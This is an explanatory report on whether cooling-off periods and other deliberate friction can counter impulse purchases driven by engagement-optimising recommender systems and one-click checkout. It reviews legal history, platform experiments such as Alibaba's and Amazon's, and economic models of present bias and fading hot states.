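# Protective Friction and Cooling-Off Periods as a Response to Engagement-Optimising Recommender Systems

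## Recommenders, impulse purchases and friction

Protective friction is a delay, step or limit that a designer or legislature adds so that people can act on their considered judgement. Its best-known legal form is the cooling-off period, a term that covers both waiting periods and withdrawal rights. A waiting period is a fixed time that must pass before a purchase can go through. A withdrawal right lets a buyer cancel a completed purchase within a fixed time without giving a reason. Both are older than online shopping, but they have drawn new interest because much of what people see and buy online now reaches them through software that predicts what they will respond to, and stored payment details let them act on that response at once.

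### Recommender systems and engagement

A recommender system is software that predicts how a person will respond to items and ranks what it shows them accordingly. The items can be videos in a YouTube feed, products in Amazon's search results, posts on Instagram, or advertisements on any of them. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group that the Knight-Georgetown Institute convened, explains for lay readers how large platforms rank items in stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. It then picks plausible candidates from a pool that can run to billions, using a method that needs little computation per item. Next, a model scores each candidate for this user at this moment. A final pass reorders the list, for instance so that one source does not fill the screen.

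The platform's aims enter mainly through the score. In the traditional design it is a weighted sum of predicted actions:

$$\text{score} = w_1 P(\text{click}) + w_2 P(\text{like}) + w_3 P(\text{share}) + \dots$$

For example, one item might have a 30% chance of a click and a 2% chance of a like, while another has a 10% chance of a click and an 8% chance of a like. If a like counts the same as a click, the first item scores 0.32 and the second 0.18. If a like counts five times as much, they score 0.40 and 0.50, so the second item now ranks higher even though the user and the items haven't changed. More complex systems train a neural network to produce the score, but someone at the platform still decides how much each past behaviour counts in the training data.

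Engagement optimisation means training or tuning a recommender to maximise measured behaviour such as clicks, viewing time or purchases. Platforms funded by advertising have a reason to do this, since people who stay longer see more advertisements. The choice of measure also matters. YouTube used click-through rate as a primary signal until about 2011 or 2012, when it moved to watch time and session length. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives two explanations, which may both be true: clicks rewarded misleading thumbnails and titles, and watch time converts more directly into advertising revenue.

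Measured behaviour is only a stand-in for what people want. At high volume it reflects fast, reactive responses more than reflective ones, according to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026). Moehring and colleagues likewise separate impulsive signals, such as liking a video without watching most of it, from deliberative ones, such as filling out a survey. They list purchases as a stated preference but also as an ambiguous signal, because some are impulse buys. A platform cannot tell from the sales record alone which purchases were impulsive.

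### What counts as an impulse purchase

An impulse purchase is an unplanned purchase that a person makes soon after feeling the urge, with little comparison or reflection. Marketing research in the 1950s and 1960s counted any unplanned purchase as an impulse purchase, but some unplanned purchases meet a plain need, as when a shopper passes the milk and remembers there is none at home. *Antecedents and consequences of impulse buying*, a meta-analysis, separates these forgotten necessities from purchases triggered by a feeling. On this view, whether a purchase is impulsive depends on how the person came to make it rather than on the type of product, so even a winter coat can be an impulse purchase.

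The definition of an impulse purchase does not include regret. Someone may be glad of an impulse purchase a year later, and may regret a sofa they spent a month researching. Counting each prevented impulse purchase as a success therefore assumes that the buyer would have regretted it, which needs evidence.

### Friction, and when it acts

Friction here means anything that makes an action slower or harder. Designers have mostly treated it as a defect, and it can be one. Companies also add friction for their own benefit, as when a subscription takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. This is an example of sludge, which is friction that makes it harder for people to do what is good for them. It is often also a dark pattern, an interface design that benefits the provider by steering people into choices they would not otherwise make.

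The standard comparison for protective friction is the speed bump, which the law professor Brett Frischmann and Susan Benesch, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, analyse at length in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (2023). They point out that a bump forbids nothing. Drivers who slow down cross it with little discomfort, while those who don't are jolted and wear down their cars. They also quote the scholar Tarleton Gillespie on its drawbacks, which include slowing ambulances and jarring cyclists, who were never speeding. Similarly, a checkout delay holds up both impulse buyers and people who made up their minds last week.

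The effect of friction depends on when it acts. Before exposure, it limits what a person sees or for how long. Examples include a daily time limit on a social media app and a feed that stops at the end of a page and waits for a tap, whereas infinite scroll loads more items before the person has an occasion to stop. Friction at this point can prevent the urge to buy, since people don't crave a particular product they haven't seen.

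Friction between the urge to buy and the commitment can take the form of a confirmation step, an extra action a person must take before a choice takes effect, such as retyping a card number. It can also take the form of a waiting period, which adds time rather than effort. For example, a shop might hold an order overnight and ask the next day whether the buyer still wants it. Because the person already wants the item at this stage, the friction has to interrupt the urge or outlast it.

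A withdrawal right lets buyers cancel after they have committed to a purchase. In France, customers who buy from a door-to-door seller have 14 days to cancel, up from 7 before a 2014 law, and for goods the period starts at delivery, according to WFDSA's *Cooling-off Period*, a list of national rules from the direct sellers' trade federation. Calling this friction is a little loose, because the right makes a sale easier to undo without slowing it down. It still belongs with friction measures because it gives buyers a second chance to consider the purchase. The legal scholar Lauren Willis also groups easy reversal with warnings, enforced reading time and comprehension tests, in a list of possible rules that Frischmann and Benesch reproduce.

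The measures also differ in whom they burden. A feed limit may hide something the person would have been glad to find. A confirmation step delays every buyer by a few seconds, including those who are certain. A withdrawal right doesn't burden buyers unless they use it, and the seller then pays for the return or recovers the cost by raising prices for everyone.

### From the doorstep to the checkout

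Cooling-off periods began as a response to salesmen. In June 1968 a British member of Parliament asked the government for a compulsory 48-hour cooling-off period before any doorstep sale became final, modelled on one that already covered hire purchase, a form of instalment credit. Hansard's *door to door sales* (1968), an entry in the official record of Parliament, reports that the minister refused on the grounds that publicity had already warned many people of the dangers, so legislation would not be justified. This was an early version of an argument still made today, that informing people is enough without also slowing them down.

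Other governments disagreed. Belgium, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden had regulated doorstep selling by the beginning of the 1970s, according to *Doorstep Selling* (Max-EuP 2012), an encyclopedia entry on European private law, and a European directive followed in 1985. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, issued its Cooling-Off Rule on 26 October 1972, and the rule took effect on 7 June 1974. It required door-to-door sellers to tell buyers, orally and in writing, that they could cancel purchases of $25 or more within three business days (FTC 1995). *The FTC's Door-to-Door Sales Rule* (1975), an article on the rule's implications for Colorado, compared the agency to a third legislature alongside Congress and the state's own.

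Officials justified cooling-off periods as protection against sales pressure. Jodie Bernstein, who directed consumer protection at the FTC in the 1990s, called buyers "especially vulnerable" to high-pressure selling away from the seller's shop. A British minister told Parliament in 1984 that a cooling-off period gave consumers time to reconsider without pressure (Hansard 1984). European law later extended the right of withdrawal from doorstep sales to timeshares, distance contracts and consumer credit, though Max-EuP 2012's *Right of Withdrawal* attributes the credit rule to concern about long and barely comprehensible contracts. A person alone with a phone faces no salesman, so anyone who wants to extend these rules to recommendation feeds has to show that the feeds exert comparable pressure.

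Amazon, meanwhile, reduced friction in the late 1990s by introducing One-Click ordering, which let returning customers buy with a single click using their stored details. In 1998 it also began using a recommendation method that linked products through customers' ratings. Chen and Schmidt (2024) argue in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* that One-Click is convenient but removes useful pause points and can easily lead to impulsive purchases.

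Some researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, began to question whether less effort is always better. They have never agreed on a name for the alternative, and *Pedagogical Friction in Password Creation* (2026) lists slow design, seamful design and programmed inefficiencies among the terms in use. The most useful term here is "microboundary", which *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (2026) credits to Cox and colleagues. A microboundary is a small obstacle that interrupts automatic use without forbidding it. The idea has some experimental support outside shopping. For example, *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that prompts to think about accuracy can improve the quality of the news people share. However, sharing a headline is free, and a shopper who has already imagined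 wearing a jacket may be harder to interrupt.

Frischmann and Benesch took the idea from design to law with "friction-in-design regulation", meaning state regulation that requires friction measures outright or requires outcomes that such measures best achieve. They note that such rules are common offline, where the law already requires product labels, age checks at bars and permits for marches. They propose comparing measures under six headings: the type of friction, its direct effect on people, the design that produces it, its purpose, when it applies, and who governs it. Their reasons for thinking that people need friction belong to the dispute about autonomy, but their legal claim is narrower. They argue that friction rules can survive the First Amendment's protection of speech, the main obstacle in the United States, if the rules apply regardless of content, as a ban on megaphones at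 night does. They do not want friction everywhere, and Frischmann observes in Speculative Friction's interview *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps* that no one proposes speed bumps every five yards.

### Chen and Schmidt's four kinds of positive friction

Zeya Chen and Ruth Schmidt classify these measures by purpose rather than timing, using two axes. The first runs from friction that inhibits action to friction that stimulates it. The second runs from friction that serves an intention the person already has to friction that widens what they notice or consider.

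| | Serves an existing goal | Opens up other possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Inhibits action** | *Saving me from myself*: timeouts and waiting periods | *Questioning assumptions*: a dialog box that prompts reflection before someone quits a program |
| **Stimulates action** | *Stimulating action*: a commitment contract that makes a person answerable to others | *Deprioritizing efficiency*: slow lanes in a grocery store, where shopping becomes a social occasion |

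Most protective friction on purchases falls under "saving me from myself". Chen and Schmidt explain it through the hot state, a temporary state of arousal or craving in which people value things differently than when they are calm. "Questioning assumptions" fits scrolling better, because the problem there is autopilot, which numbs impulses, whereas a hot state heightens them. A pop-up that gets an absent-minded scroller to pay attention may therefore do nothing for a shopper who is already alert and wants the product.

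Chen and Schmidt built the model from examples and did not test it in an experiment, so it is best read as a vocabulary. In their account, "saving me from myself" depends on clear goals and a concrete motivation to change. A person who sets a spending limit on their own account meets that condition, but a law that slows every buyer also affects people who have no such goal.

### Two questions about any pause

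Protective friction sometimes changes what people do, but sometimes they find a way round it. WhatsApp let users forward a message to only one chat at a time once it had already gone through five or more forwards. Frischmann and Benesch cite the company's report that the spread of highly forwarded messages then fell by 70%. Tesla's driver-assistance software requires a hand on the steering wheel, but Chen and Schmidt describe drivers who imitated a hand by hanging weights on the wheel or wedging in an orange.

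The second question is whether the change moves people towards what they would endorse. A workable standard is Moehring and colleagues' notion of long-term user value, meaning outcomes that match a person's deliberative, forward-looking preferences. Suppose an overnight hold cuts a shop's sales by a tenth. Some of the missing buyers will have decided they didn't want the item. Others will have forgotten, missed the discount, or bought the same thing from a shop without the hold. The sales figure would be the same in every case, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as whether buyers return fewer items, whether non-buyers are glad a month later that they didn't buy, and whether people who know about the hold would switch it on for themselves.

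## How recommendation shortens the time between wanting and buying

Buying something used to involve delays that nobody had designed. A shopper had to notice a want, find a seller, compare the options and get out a wallet, and could lose interest at any point. Recommender systems and stored payment details remove much of this delay through the anticipatory loop, a cycle in which a recommender predicts a want, shows an item that triggers it, records the response and predicts again.

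### The anticipatory loop, step by step

The loop begins with a record of behaviour. *Randomized algorithms for precise measurement of differentially-private, personalized recommendations* (2023) describes a sample of advertising logs that the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba published from its shopping site Taobao. The sample has 26 million records covering 1.14 million users over eight days, and each record lists the user, the time, the advertisement and whether the user clicked. Other tables give the price and category of each advertised item, and the gender, age band, spending level and student status of each user. Researchers use the data to predict how likely a user is to click on a given advertisement, based on that user's shopping history.

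A search engine needs a typed query, but a recommender can work from the log of a shopper's past behaviour, so the shopper doesn't have to put a want into words. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* that a recommender needs no direct input from the customer.

The recommender then picks candidates. The platform that Yuan and colleagues studied narrows down its two billion products with collaborative filtering, which relies on patterns in what many customers have viewed and bought. Someone who has been looking at tents may see sleeping bags and camping stoves because other people who looked at tents went on to buy them. This removes the time spent searching, and it can show a shopper a stove before they have thought about cooking or searched for one.

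Scoring replaces much of the shopper's own comparison. A careful shopper would compare stoves by price, weight and reviews, but the model ranks them by how likely this shopper is to respond. The two rankings may well agree, but they don't have to. Better predictions increase sales. *Learning to Personalize Recommendation based on Customers' Shopping Intents* (2023) reports tests on two Amazon features, in which some customers kept the old recommender and others got a new one that inferred what they were shopping for from the sequence of their past activity. Sales rose by 7.2% on one feature and 8.0% on the other, and revenue rose by 12% and 16% respectively.

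Showing items also influences people's choices. In their survey *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, Jesse and Jannach (2020) treat recommendations as nudges, which are features of the setting in which people choose that steer them without forcing them. Nearly all recommenders hide most of the options and put some of the rest at the top. They add that the inventors of the term "nudge" meant it to benefit the person choosing, and that a label such as "Amazon's Choice" may or may not do so.

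Finally, the platform records what the person did and updates its predictions, either by retraining the model or by feeding the new behaviour into it. A shopper who lingers over a stove on Monday may find stoves at the top of the page on Tuesday, and can then resume searching and comparing without starting over.

### Shops inside feeds, and items that come back

Shops built into video feeds shorten the route further. A viewer watches someone cook on the stove, taps a product tag and pays without leaving the app. The viewer may have opened the app to be entertained, with no shopping list or budget in mind.

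Retargeting is the repeated advertising of items a person has already viewed. The shop logs the visit, and an advertising network then shows the person the same product on news sites and social media over the following days. Leaving a shop used to be a fairly good way to forget what was in it. Retargeting makes forgetting harder, which matters for any rule that relies on an urge fading while the buyer waits. It may also discourage people from looking elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues cite research by Fong in which targeted offers in a category that customers had bought from before increased purchases in that category and reduced searching.

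The time a recommender saves leads to a quick purchase only if payment is quick too. Amazon held a United States patent on one-click ordering from 1999 until September 2017. After it expired, Magento and Shopify, which supply software to online shops, were among the first to introduce their own versions, and one-click ordering has since spread to social media platforms such as Instagram, according to *Fewer Clicks, More Purchases* (Unal and Park, 2021). Buy now, pay later services go further by delaying the payment itself.

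*Swipe, Click, Regret* (2025), an opinion article, makes Chen and Schmidt's objection to One-Click more harshly, extends it to deferred payment, and laments the loss of "the sacred pause time for contemplation". It presents no data of its own and concedes that its proposed remedies, including prompts to pause, still need trials.

### Why engagement can diverge from what people want

Shortening the time between wanting and buying is not harmful in itself. A recommender that finds the right stove in ten seconds helps the buyer. It becomes a problem when the recommender learns from responses that are a poor guide to what people want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that this can happen even when the platform has the best intentions. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips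 and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

Their model gives each person an impulsive self and a reflective self, who share one feed. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self looks ahead, and its preferences count as what the person really wants. Four quantities determine what happens:

- $\bar{v}$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
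- $W$ is the value of whatever else the person could have done in the time one item takes.
- $q$ is the span of the content, the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- $p$ is the "moreishness" of the content, the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. When it does, the person moves on to the next item automatically, without considering whether to stop.

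A session therefore has two phases. The reflective self is interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $\bar{v}-W$ from each. After that it would like to leave, but it has to wait for an item that fails to grip the impulsive self. This takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which costs $W$ and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives the expected net benefit $S$ and the expected session length $T$:

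$$E[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the expected benefit is negative, the person does not open the app at all and both quantities are zero.

The platform observes $T$ but not $S$. To see why this matters, suppose $W = 1$, $\bar{v} = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$, and the platform changes only the moreishness of what it shows.

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
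|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Sessions get longer down to the fourth row, while the user gets less and less out of them. For content that varies only in moreishness, the paper's main result is that the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero. As long as the user gains anything from visiting, a little more moreishness lengthens the session, so a platform guided by session data keeps increasing moreishness until the user is about to quit. If it goes any further, the user goes "cold turkey", and the platform sees a loyal customer leave for no apparent reason.

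Better content could also produce the same 15-item session. This happens if $p$ stays at 0 and the span $q$ rises to about 0.933, but the user's net benefit is then 7.5. The two cases cannot be distinguished by session length alone. A browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed purely for the user's benefit would have the same problem if it could observe only behaviour, so replacing the advertising business model would not be enough to solve it.

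Content with impulsive appeal can still be good for users. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish, as a well-told story might. If the value of an item in the example rises by $0.4p$, the net benefit peaks at 6 when $p$ is 0.5, compared with 5 when the content is not moreish at all. The longest session, at nearly 19 items, still leaves the user with no net benefit. A designer who removed everything tempting would therefore leave this user worse off than at the peak, but better off than a designer who maximised viewing time.

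The model is theoretical and assumes that people can correctly estimate how much they will get out of a visit. It also assumes that the feed does not adapt during a session, though real feeds do. It concerns viewing rather than buying, but it extends fairly naturally to shopping. Typing in a card number gives the reflective self a moment to take over, and a stored card removes most of that moment.

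### Temptation and enrichment

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, move the question from how long people stay to which item they pick. Each item has an enrichment value $u$, which is what the person gets from it, and a temptation value $v$, which is its immediate pull. People choose whatever has the highest score

$$\lambda u + (1-\lambda)v$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight they give to enrichment when choosing. They also always have an outside option, something they could do away from the platform.

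A person with $\lambda = 0.25$ gives temptation three times the weight of enrichment. A documentary with enrichment $u = 8$ and temptation $v = 2$ scores 3.5, and going for a walk, with $u = 5$ and $v = 2$, scores 2.75, so the person watches the documentary. If the platform then adds a compilation of clips with $u = 1$ and $v = 6$, it scores 4.75, the person watches that instead, and enrichment drops from 8 to 1. In conventional models an extra recommendation cannot hurt, since people are free to ignore it, but in a model with temptation the harm can be arbitrarily large.

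Recommending only worthy things does not work either. One of the three researchers kept a Netflix DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* for four months and returned it unwatched. Anwar and colleagues prove that a recommender with full knowledge of a person's preferences does best by recommending, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment given what the person would otherwise do. For someone who would otherwise gamble online, that might be a popular science programme. A recommender that optimises only for clicks would offer cat videos. When the alternatives off the platform were worse, it did better in their simulations than a recommender that offered only worthy items.

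Their method outperformed both in simulations with 1,000 artificial users. They also tried it on ratings from MovieLens, a film-rating site, but had to simulate the clicks and assumed that the ratings reflected only enrichment. The model has not yet been tested on live viewers. It was also built for video and film, where the person must pick one thing to watch. A shopper's most important alternative is usually to buy nothing, and a tempting jacket can draw them away from that as easily as from a better jacket.

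### Do recommenders cause purchases?

These models assume that what a platform shows changes what people choose. The largest experiment on purchases comes from Alibaba, which stopped using personal data in its homepage recommendations for some customers on an ordinary day in summer 2019. Yuan and colleagues analysed 555,800 customers, whom the platform had randomly assigned. In the control group, the recommender could use each customer's demographics, browsing, clicks and purchases. In the treatment group, it used only data on products and merchants, so people mostly saw popular products, and the top thousand items made up almost 90% of what they were shown.

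Customers in the treatment group clicked on 1.1% of the products they saw on the homepage, compared with 4.5% in the control group, and average homepage spending fell from 1.363 to 0.257 per customer. USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a summary of the experiment, describes this as an 81% decline in purchases, but that figure covers only the homepage. Customers also viewed 7% more products and spent 6.4% more through the search bar, which made up for 52.8% of the lost homepage sales.

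Overall, spending through search and the homepage fell by roughly 5%, from about 10.5 to about 10.0 per customer. This estimate takes usual search spending to be about 9.1, since the extra 0.584 per customer was a 6.4% increase. Personalisation on the homepage does seem to cause purchases, but far fewer than the 81% suggests. Even the 5% may overstate lost sales, because the experiment lasted one day and some customers may have bought the item the next day.

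The experiment also bears on whether recommendations create wants or only serve them. Without personal data, the recommender showed over 320% more furniture and groceries, which sell to almost anyone, and customers viewed 26% more of these products through search as well. When the recommender showed them things unrelated to their earlier interests, they also searched with more generic words, as people do when they start exploring. Yuan and colleagues call this demand formation. In contrast, the recommender showed 91% fewer clothes, and customers viewed 9% more clothes through search. In categories they already cared about, they typed longer and more specific queries, which suggests that they knew what they wanted and had been relying on the homepage to show it to them. Yuan and colleagues call this demand fulfilment.

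A cooling-off rule should probably treat wants created by the feed differently from wants people already had. A pause gives people a chance to find out whether a new want lasts, but when they already wanted the item, it mostly brings back the inconvenience of searching.

### Purchases that would have happened anyway

An older study of Amazon suggests that much of what recommenders do falls into the second category. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, used browsing records from September 2013 to May 2014 for 2.1 million people who had agreed to share their history through a toolbar. About 30% of visits to product pages came through a recommendation, but someone who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway.

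To separate clicks caused by recommendations from clicks that would have happened anyway, Sharma and colleagues looked for Amazon products whose traffic suddenly jumped to at least five times its normal level, while direct visits to the products recommended alongside them stayed roughly constant. An author's television appearance might send many people to the page for a new book. If demand for a recommended book has not changed, any extra clicks on it must come from the recommendation. About 3% of the additional visitors clicked through to a recommended product. Applying that rate to ordinary traffic, the researchers found that at least 75% of the recommendation clicks Amazon normally received would probably have happened without the recommendation. They call these "convenience clicks".

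The estimate covers only page views, because the toolbar could not identify purchases on encrypted pages, and only the "Customers who bought this also bought" list. It is also based on people who arrived during surges in traffic. They may be less interested in browsing than regular visitors, in which case the true causal share would be higher. But earlier randomised trials that Sharma and colleagues review also found modest effects. In one from 2012, a Latin American shopping site turned recommendations on or off for 600,000 users for a month, and page views per user were 5% to 9% higher with them on. The technology in these studies is now outdated, and the Amazon tests of 2023 show that better prediction can still add several per cent to sales on a recommendation feature.

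Convenience clicks still save people time. When 75% of the visits would have happened anyway, the recommender has added little to the number of things people look at, but it has spared them a search each time. Sharma and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that recommenders don't create most wants, but it doesn't count against the idea that they shorten the route to a purchase. It does weaken the case for slowing everyone down, because most of the people made to wait would have visited the product page anyway.

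### One-click checkout and spending

The evidence on payment comes from a retailer in Asia that sells shoes, clothes and other consumer goods, and that introduced one-click buying in January 2017. Unal and Park matched 977 customers who signed up in the following nine months with customers who did not, based on purchase history and other characteristics, and compared how their spending changed. Over the next 12 months, adopters spent 17.4% more than they otherwise would have, with 5.1% more orders and 6.2% more items per order. The increase in spending was 29.7% in the first three months and then shrank. Adopters' spending in the retailer's physical shops did not change significantly, so the extra spending was not shifted from there.

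The published version reports larger effects. Lee (2023), in *One-click checkout increases spending and engagement, shows study*, a Cornell University release, reports that spending rose 28.5% over 15 months, with customers buying 43% more often and buying 36% more items. Both versions use data from the same 977 customers, and the longer period cannot explain the difference because the effect in the earlier version faded with time. The size of the effect evidently depends a good deal on how the researchers estimate it, though both versions found an increase.

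Customers also chose whether to sign up, which is a more serious problem. People who expect to buy more from a shop have a reason to store their card there, and matching customers on past behaviour cannot fully account for a plan they have only just made. A randomised experiment would settle this, but Unal and Park explain that a retailer would find it hard to run one for a year.

Unal and Park tested whether impulse buying explained the rise in spending, using returned goods as a sign of regret. One-click buying raised the number of items returned by 1.4% and the share of purchases returned by 0.8%. These changes are small compared with the rise in spending, and Unal and Park call them "somewhat limited evidence" for impulse buying. They prefer the explanation that an easier checkout made the whole site more pleasant to use. Customers who adopted one-click buying visited more often, looked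 at more pages and bought from more categories. They used the one-click button for only 51% of their later orders, and those orders looked much like the rest.

Returns are a weak measure of impulse buying, though, because many people keep things they regret when returning them is a nuisance or the item cost little. Unal and Park also suggest that people might regret quick purchases less because they lose track of what they spent, even if they chose no more wisely. In earlier research by Dutta and colleagues, people who paid in one step remembered their past spending less well than people who paid in several.

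The ordinary online checkout already gives shoppers an unplanned pause. Lee cites an estimate that 70% of online shoppers leave before paying, partly because paying is complicated. Some will have decided against the purchase, and others will have given up in annoyance. Retailers have no reason to distinguish the two when they simplify the form.

### The interval itself

Few studies measure the time from urge to purchase directly. Unal and Park count purchases by the month. Alibaba recorded the time of every click and purchase in its experiment, but the findings are about how much people viewed, clicked and spent. The claim that recommendation shortens the interval is therefore inferred from evidence that people search more when recommendations get worse and buy more when paying takes fewer steps.

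*The Dynamics of Viral Marketing* (Leskovec, Adamic and Huberman, 2007) has the closest historical data, from a retailer that let customers email friends about a book, film or album they had just bought. Between 2001 and 2003 customers made 15.6 million recommendations, which led to at least 170,000 recorded purchases, or about one for every 92. Leskovec and colleagues could examine the lag between recommendation and purchase because the retailer had stored both dates, although the purchase dates contained errors. The lag also depended partly on the retailer's 10% discount for the friend, which lasted only a week.

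Even accurate dates would show when a person first saw an item, which is not always when they started to want it. One buyer may scroll past a pair of boots for a month and want them only once the weather turns, while another may have wanted them all year and buy within seconds of seeing them at the right price. The log would show a slow purchase for the first buyer and a fast one for the second, although the second had thought about it for far longer.

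## Why a delay can change a choice, and when it does not

A delay before a purchase matters only if something changes while the buyer waits. During an overnight hold, a craving might fade, the buyer might remember owning something similar, or they might get annoyed and give up. Which of these happens depends on why they were about to buy. Researchers have several rival explanations of that, some implying that a day's wait would prevent the purchase and others that the buyer would return the next day and buy anyway.

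### Present bias

Present bias means giving more weight to what happens now than to anything later. Economists usually model it by multiplying all later benefits and costs by a single number β between 0 and 1. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) took this method from earlier work on how much one generation cares about the next. A person whose β is 0.7 values a benefit tomorrow, or next week, at 70% of the same benefit now. The full formula also includes an ordinary discount rate, but it makes almost no difference over a few days.

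O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, apply the idea to activities with an immediate reward and a delayed cost, which is how many impulse purchases work. If the reward is $g$ and the cost is $c$, a person buys now if

$$g - \beta c > 0$$

When the same person considers buying on a later day, both the reward and the cost are in the future, so they weigh $\beta(g - c)$ instead.

For example, someone playing a phone game might see an offer of extra lives. The lives are worth 40 to them right away, but the money would otherwise buy something worth 50 later. Their β is 0.7.

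- Asked today about buying today, they get 40 − 0.7 × 50 = +5, so they say yes.
- Asked today about buying tomorrow, they get 0.7 × (40 − 50) = −7, so they say no.
- When tomorrow comes, they get +5 again, so they say yes.

If the game made everyone wait a day before paying, the player would expect to turn the offer down but would accept it when the day was up, so the delay alone would only postpone the purchase.

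The cost counts as "later" even if the game charges the card immediately. *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) explains that what matters is when people feel the benefits and costs, and that spending money usually means giving up something they would have consumed in the future. Postponing the payment should therefore make little difference to present-biased buyers unless they are short of cash.

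In this model a purchase is a mistake only if the reward lies between $\beta c$ and $c$, or between 35 and 50 for the player. Below 35 the offer doesn't tempt them, and above 50 it is worth the money. A single mistaken purchase can therefore cost them at most $(1-\beta)c$, or 15. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger estimated β at 0.90 in an experiment on when people choose to do tedious work, and at that value the player could lose at most 5. Present bias of this size is a better explanation for a habit of small purchases that add up than for one large purchase that somebody bitterly regrets.

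### Delays that do work against present bias

The same delay works if it falls between paying and enjoying the purchase. Suppose the game delivers the extra lives a day after payment. The player then compares two future amounts when deciding whether to pay, gets −7 and refuses. According to Inverse, researchers tried something similar with vending machines, using delays to nudge people from M&M's towards granola bars, and suggested that employers might prefer this to taxing junk food.

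It isn't clear how long the reward has to be delayed. In an experiment by McClure and colleagues, people showed present bias when the earliest reward came immediately, but no detectable bias when all the rewards were delayed by ten minutes. *Temptation* (2024) cites a study by Augenblick of unpleasant work tasks, in which present bias faded over about three days, mostly within the first two. A ten-minute delay may therefore be long enough for a choice about a snack but too short for some other choices.

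Most physical goods that people order online already come with a delay of this kind. A jacket ordered on Monday that arrives on Thursday isn't an immediate reward, so present bias shouldn't make people buy too many jackets, though it should make them buy too many film downloads and takeaway meals. People who enjoy looking forward to a parcel may be an exception, because they get some of the reward as soon as they order. O'Donoghue and Rabin list this anticipation among the things that researchers have confused with present bias.

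A delay also works if the person has to decide in advance and can't go back on the decision. In Laibson's model, people hold some of their wealth in an asset that takes one period to sell, so anyone who wants to spend it tomorrow has to start the sale today. Today they would rather be thrifty tomorrow, so they don't start it. A spending limit that takes a day to raise would work the same way. The player can't buy the extra lives now, and asking for a higher limit to buy them tomorrow is worth −7, so they don't ask. The next day they face the same choice and again don't ask. By contrast, a shop that holds the order for a day and then asks "Do you still want this?" is asking when the reward is immediate again.

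Instant credit removes this protection, because people can borrow against the asset without waiting. Laibson notes that 16% of American families had a general-purpose credit card in 1970 and 54% had one by 1989. He calculates that a person with a β of 0.8 would need a one-off payment of 1.6% of output to be as well off with instant credit as without it, and a person with a β of 0.6 would need 9.0%. His model leaves out emergencies, the main reason to want money quickly. Maxted (2023), whose model includes uncertain income and costly borrowing, finds that present bias can do people a lot of harm and that slow-to-sell assets do little to reduce it.

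There is some evidence that people choose more carefully when they choose ahead. Progressive Grocer's *Mom Was Right* describes a study of 394 employees who had to order lunch at least half an hour before collecting it. The further ahead they ordered, the fewer calories they ordered and ate, though people who order early may be careful eaters anyway. Choosing ahead doesn't always make people more cautious. *Time Delay and Investment Decisions* (2020) reports an experiment in Tanzania in which people put about 11% more of their money into a risky asset when their plan would take effect in four weeks than when it took effect at once.

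Knowing about one's own present bias is no substitute for a binding choice. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a person who can see one film over the next four Saturdays, when the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 in turn. Someone without present bias waits for the last film. Someone with a β of 0.5 counts any later film at half its value. If they are naive and expect to be patient in future, they skip the first two films but take the third, because 8 now is worth more than half of 13. A sophisticated person knows in the second week that they would take the 8 a week later, and half of 8 is less than 5, so they would take the 5. They foresee this in the first week, and half of 5 is less than 3, so they see the worst film of the four. Similarly, shoppers who are sure they will give in after a waiting period have little reason to resist now.

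### Hot states that fade

Present bias changes how much weight people give to the future. In a hot state, the item itself seems more valuable for a while. People in a hot state then go wrong if they expect the feeling to last, and Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, find a good deal of evidence that they do. People generally know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. The paper describes this with a number α between 0 and 1:

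$$\text{predicted value} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{true future value} + \alpha\times\text{current value}$$

If α is 0, people predict their tastes correctly. If it is 1, they assume that they will always feel as they do now.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack that would arrive a week later, just after lunch, when they could expect to be full. Among workers who were hungry when they chose, 42% picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 26% of those who had just eaten. Present bias can't explain the difference, since everyone had to wait a week for the snack.

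To see what a delay does here, suppose that a hammock appears in someone's feed on a hot afternoon. It has a lasting value of 30 to them and costs 50. The excitement of seeing it adds another 40, and this halves every six hours. After $t$ hours the hammock seems to be worth

$$30 + 40 \times 2^{-t/6}$$

| Time since seeing the hammock | Apparent value | Buys at 50? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 70 | Yes |
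| 1 hour | 65.6 | Yes |
| 6 hours | 50 | Undecided |
| 24 hours | 32.5 | No |
| 24 hours, with a new advertisement that adds 20 | 52.5 | Yes |

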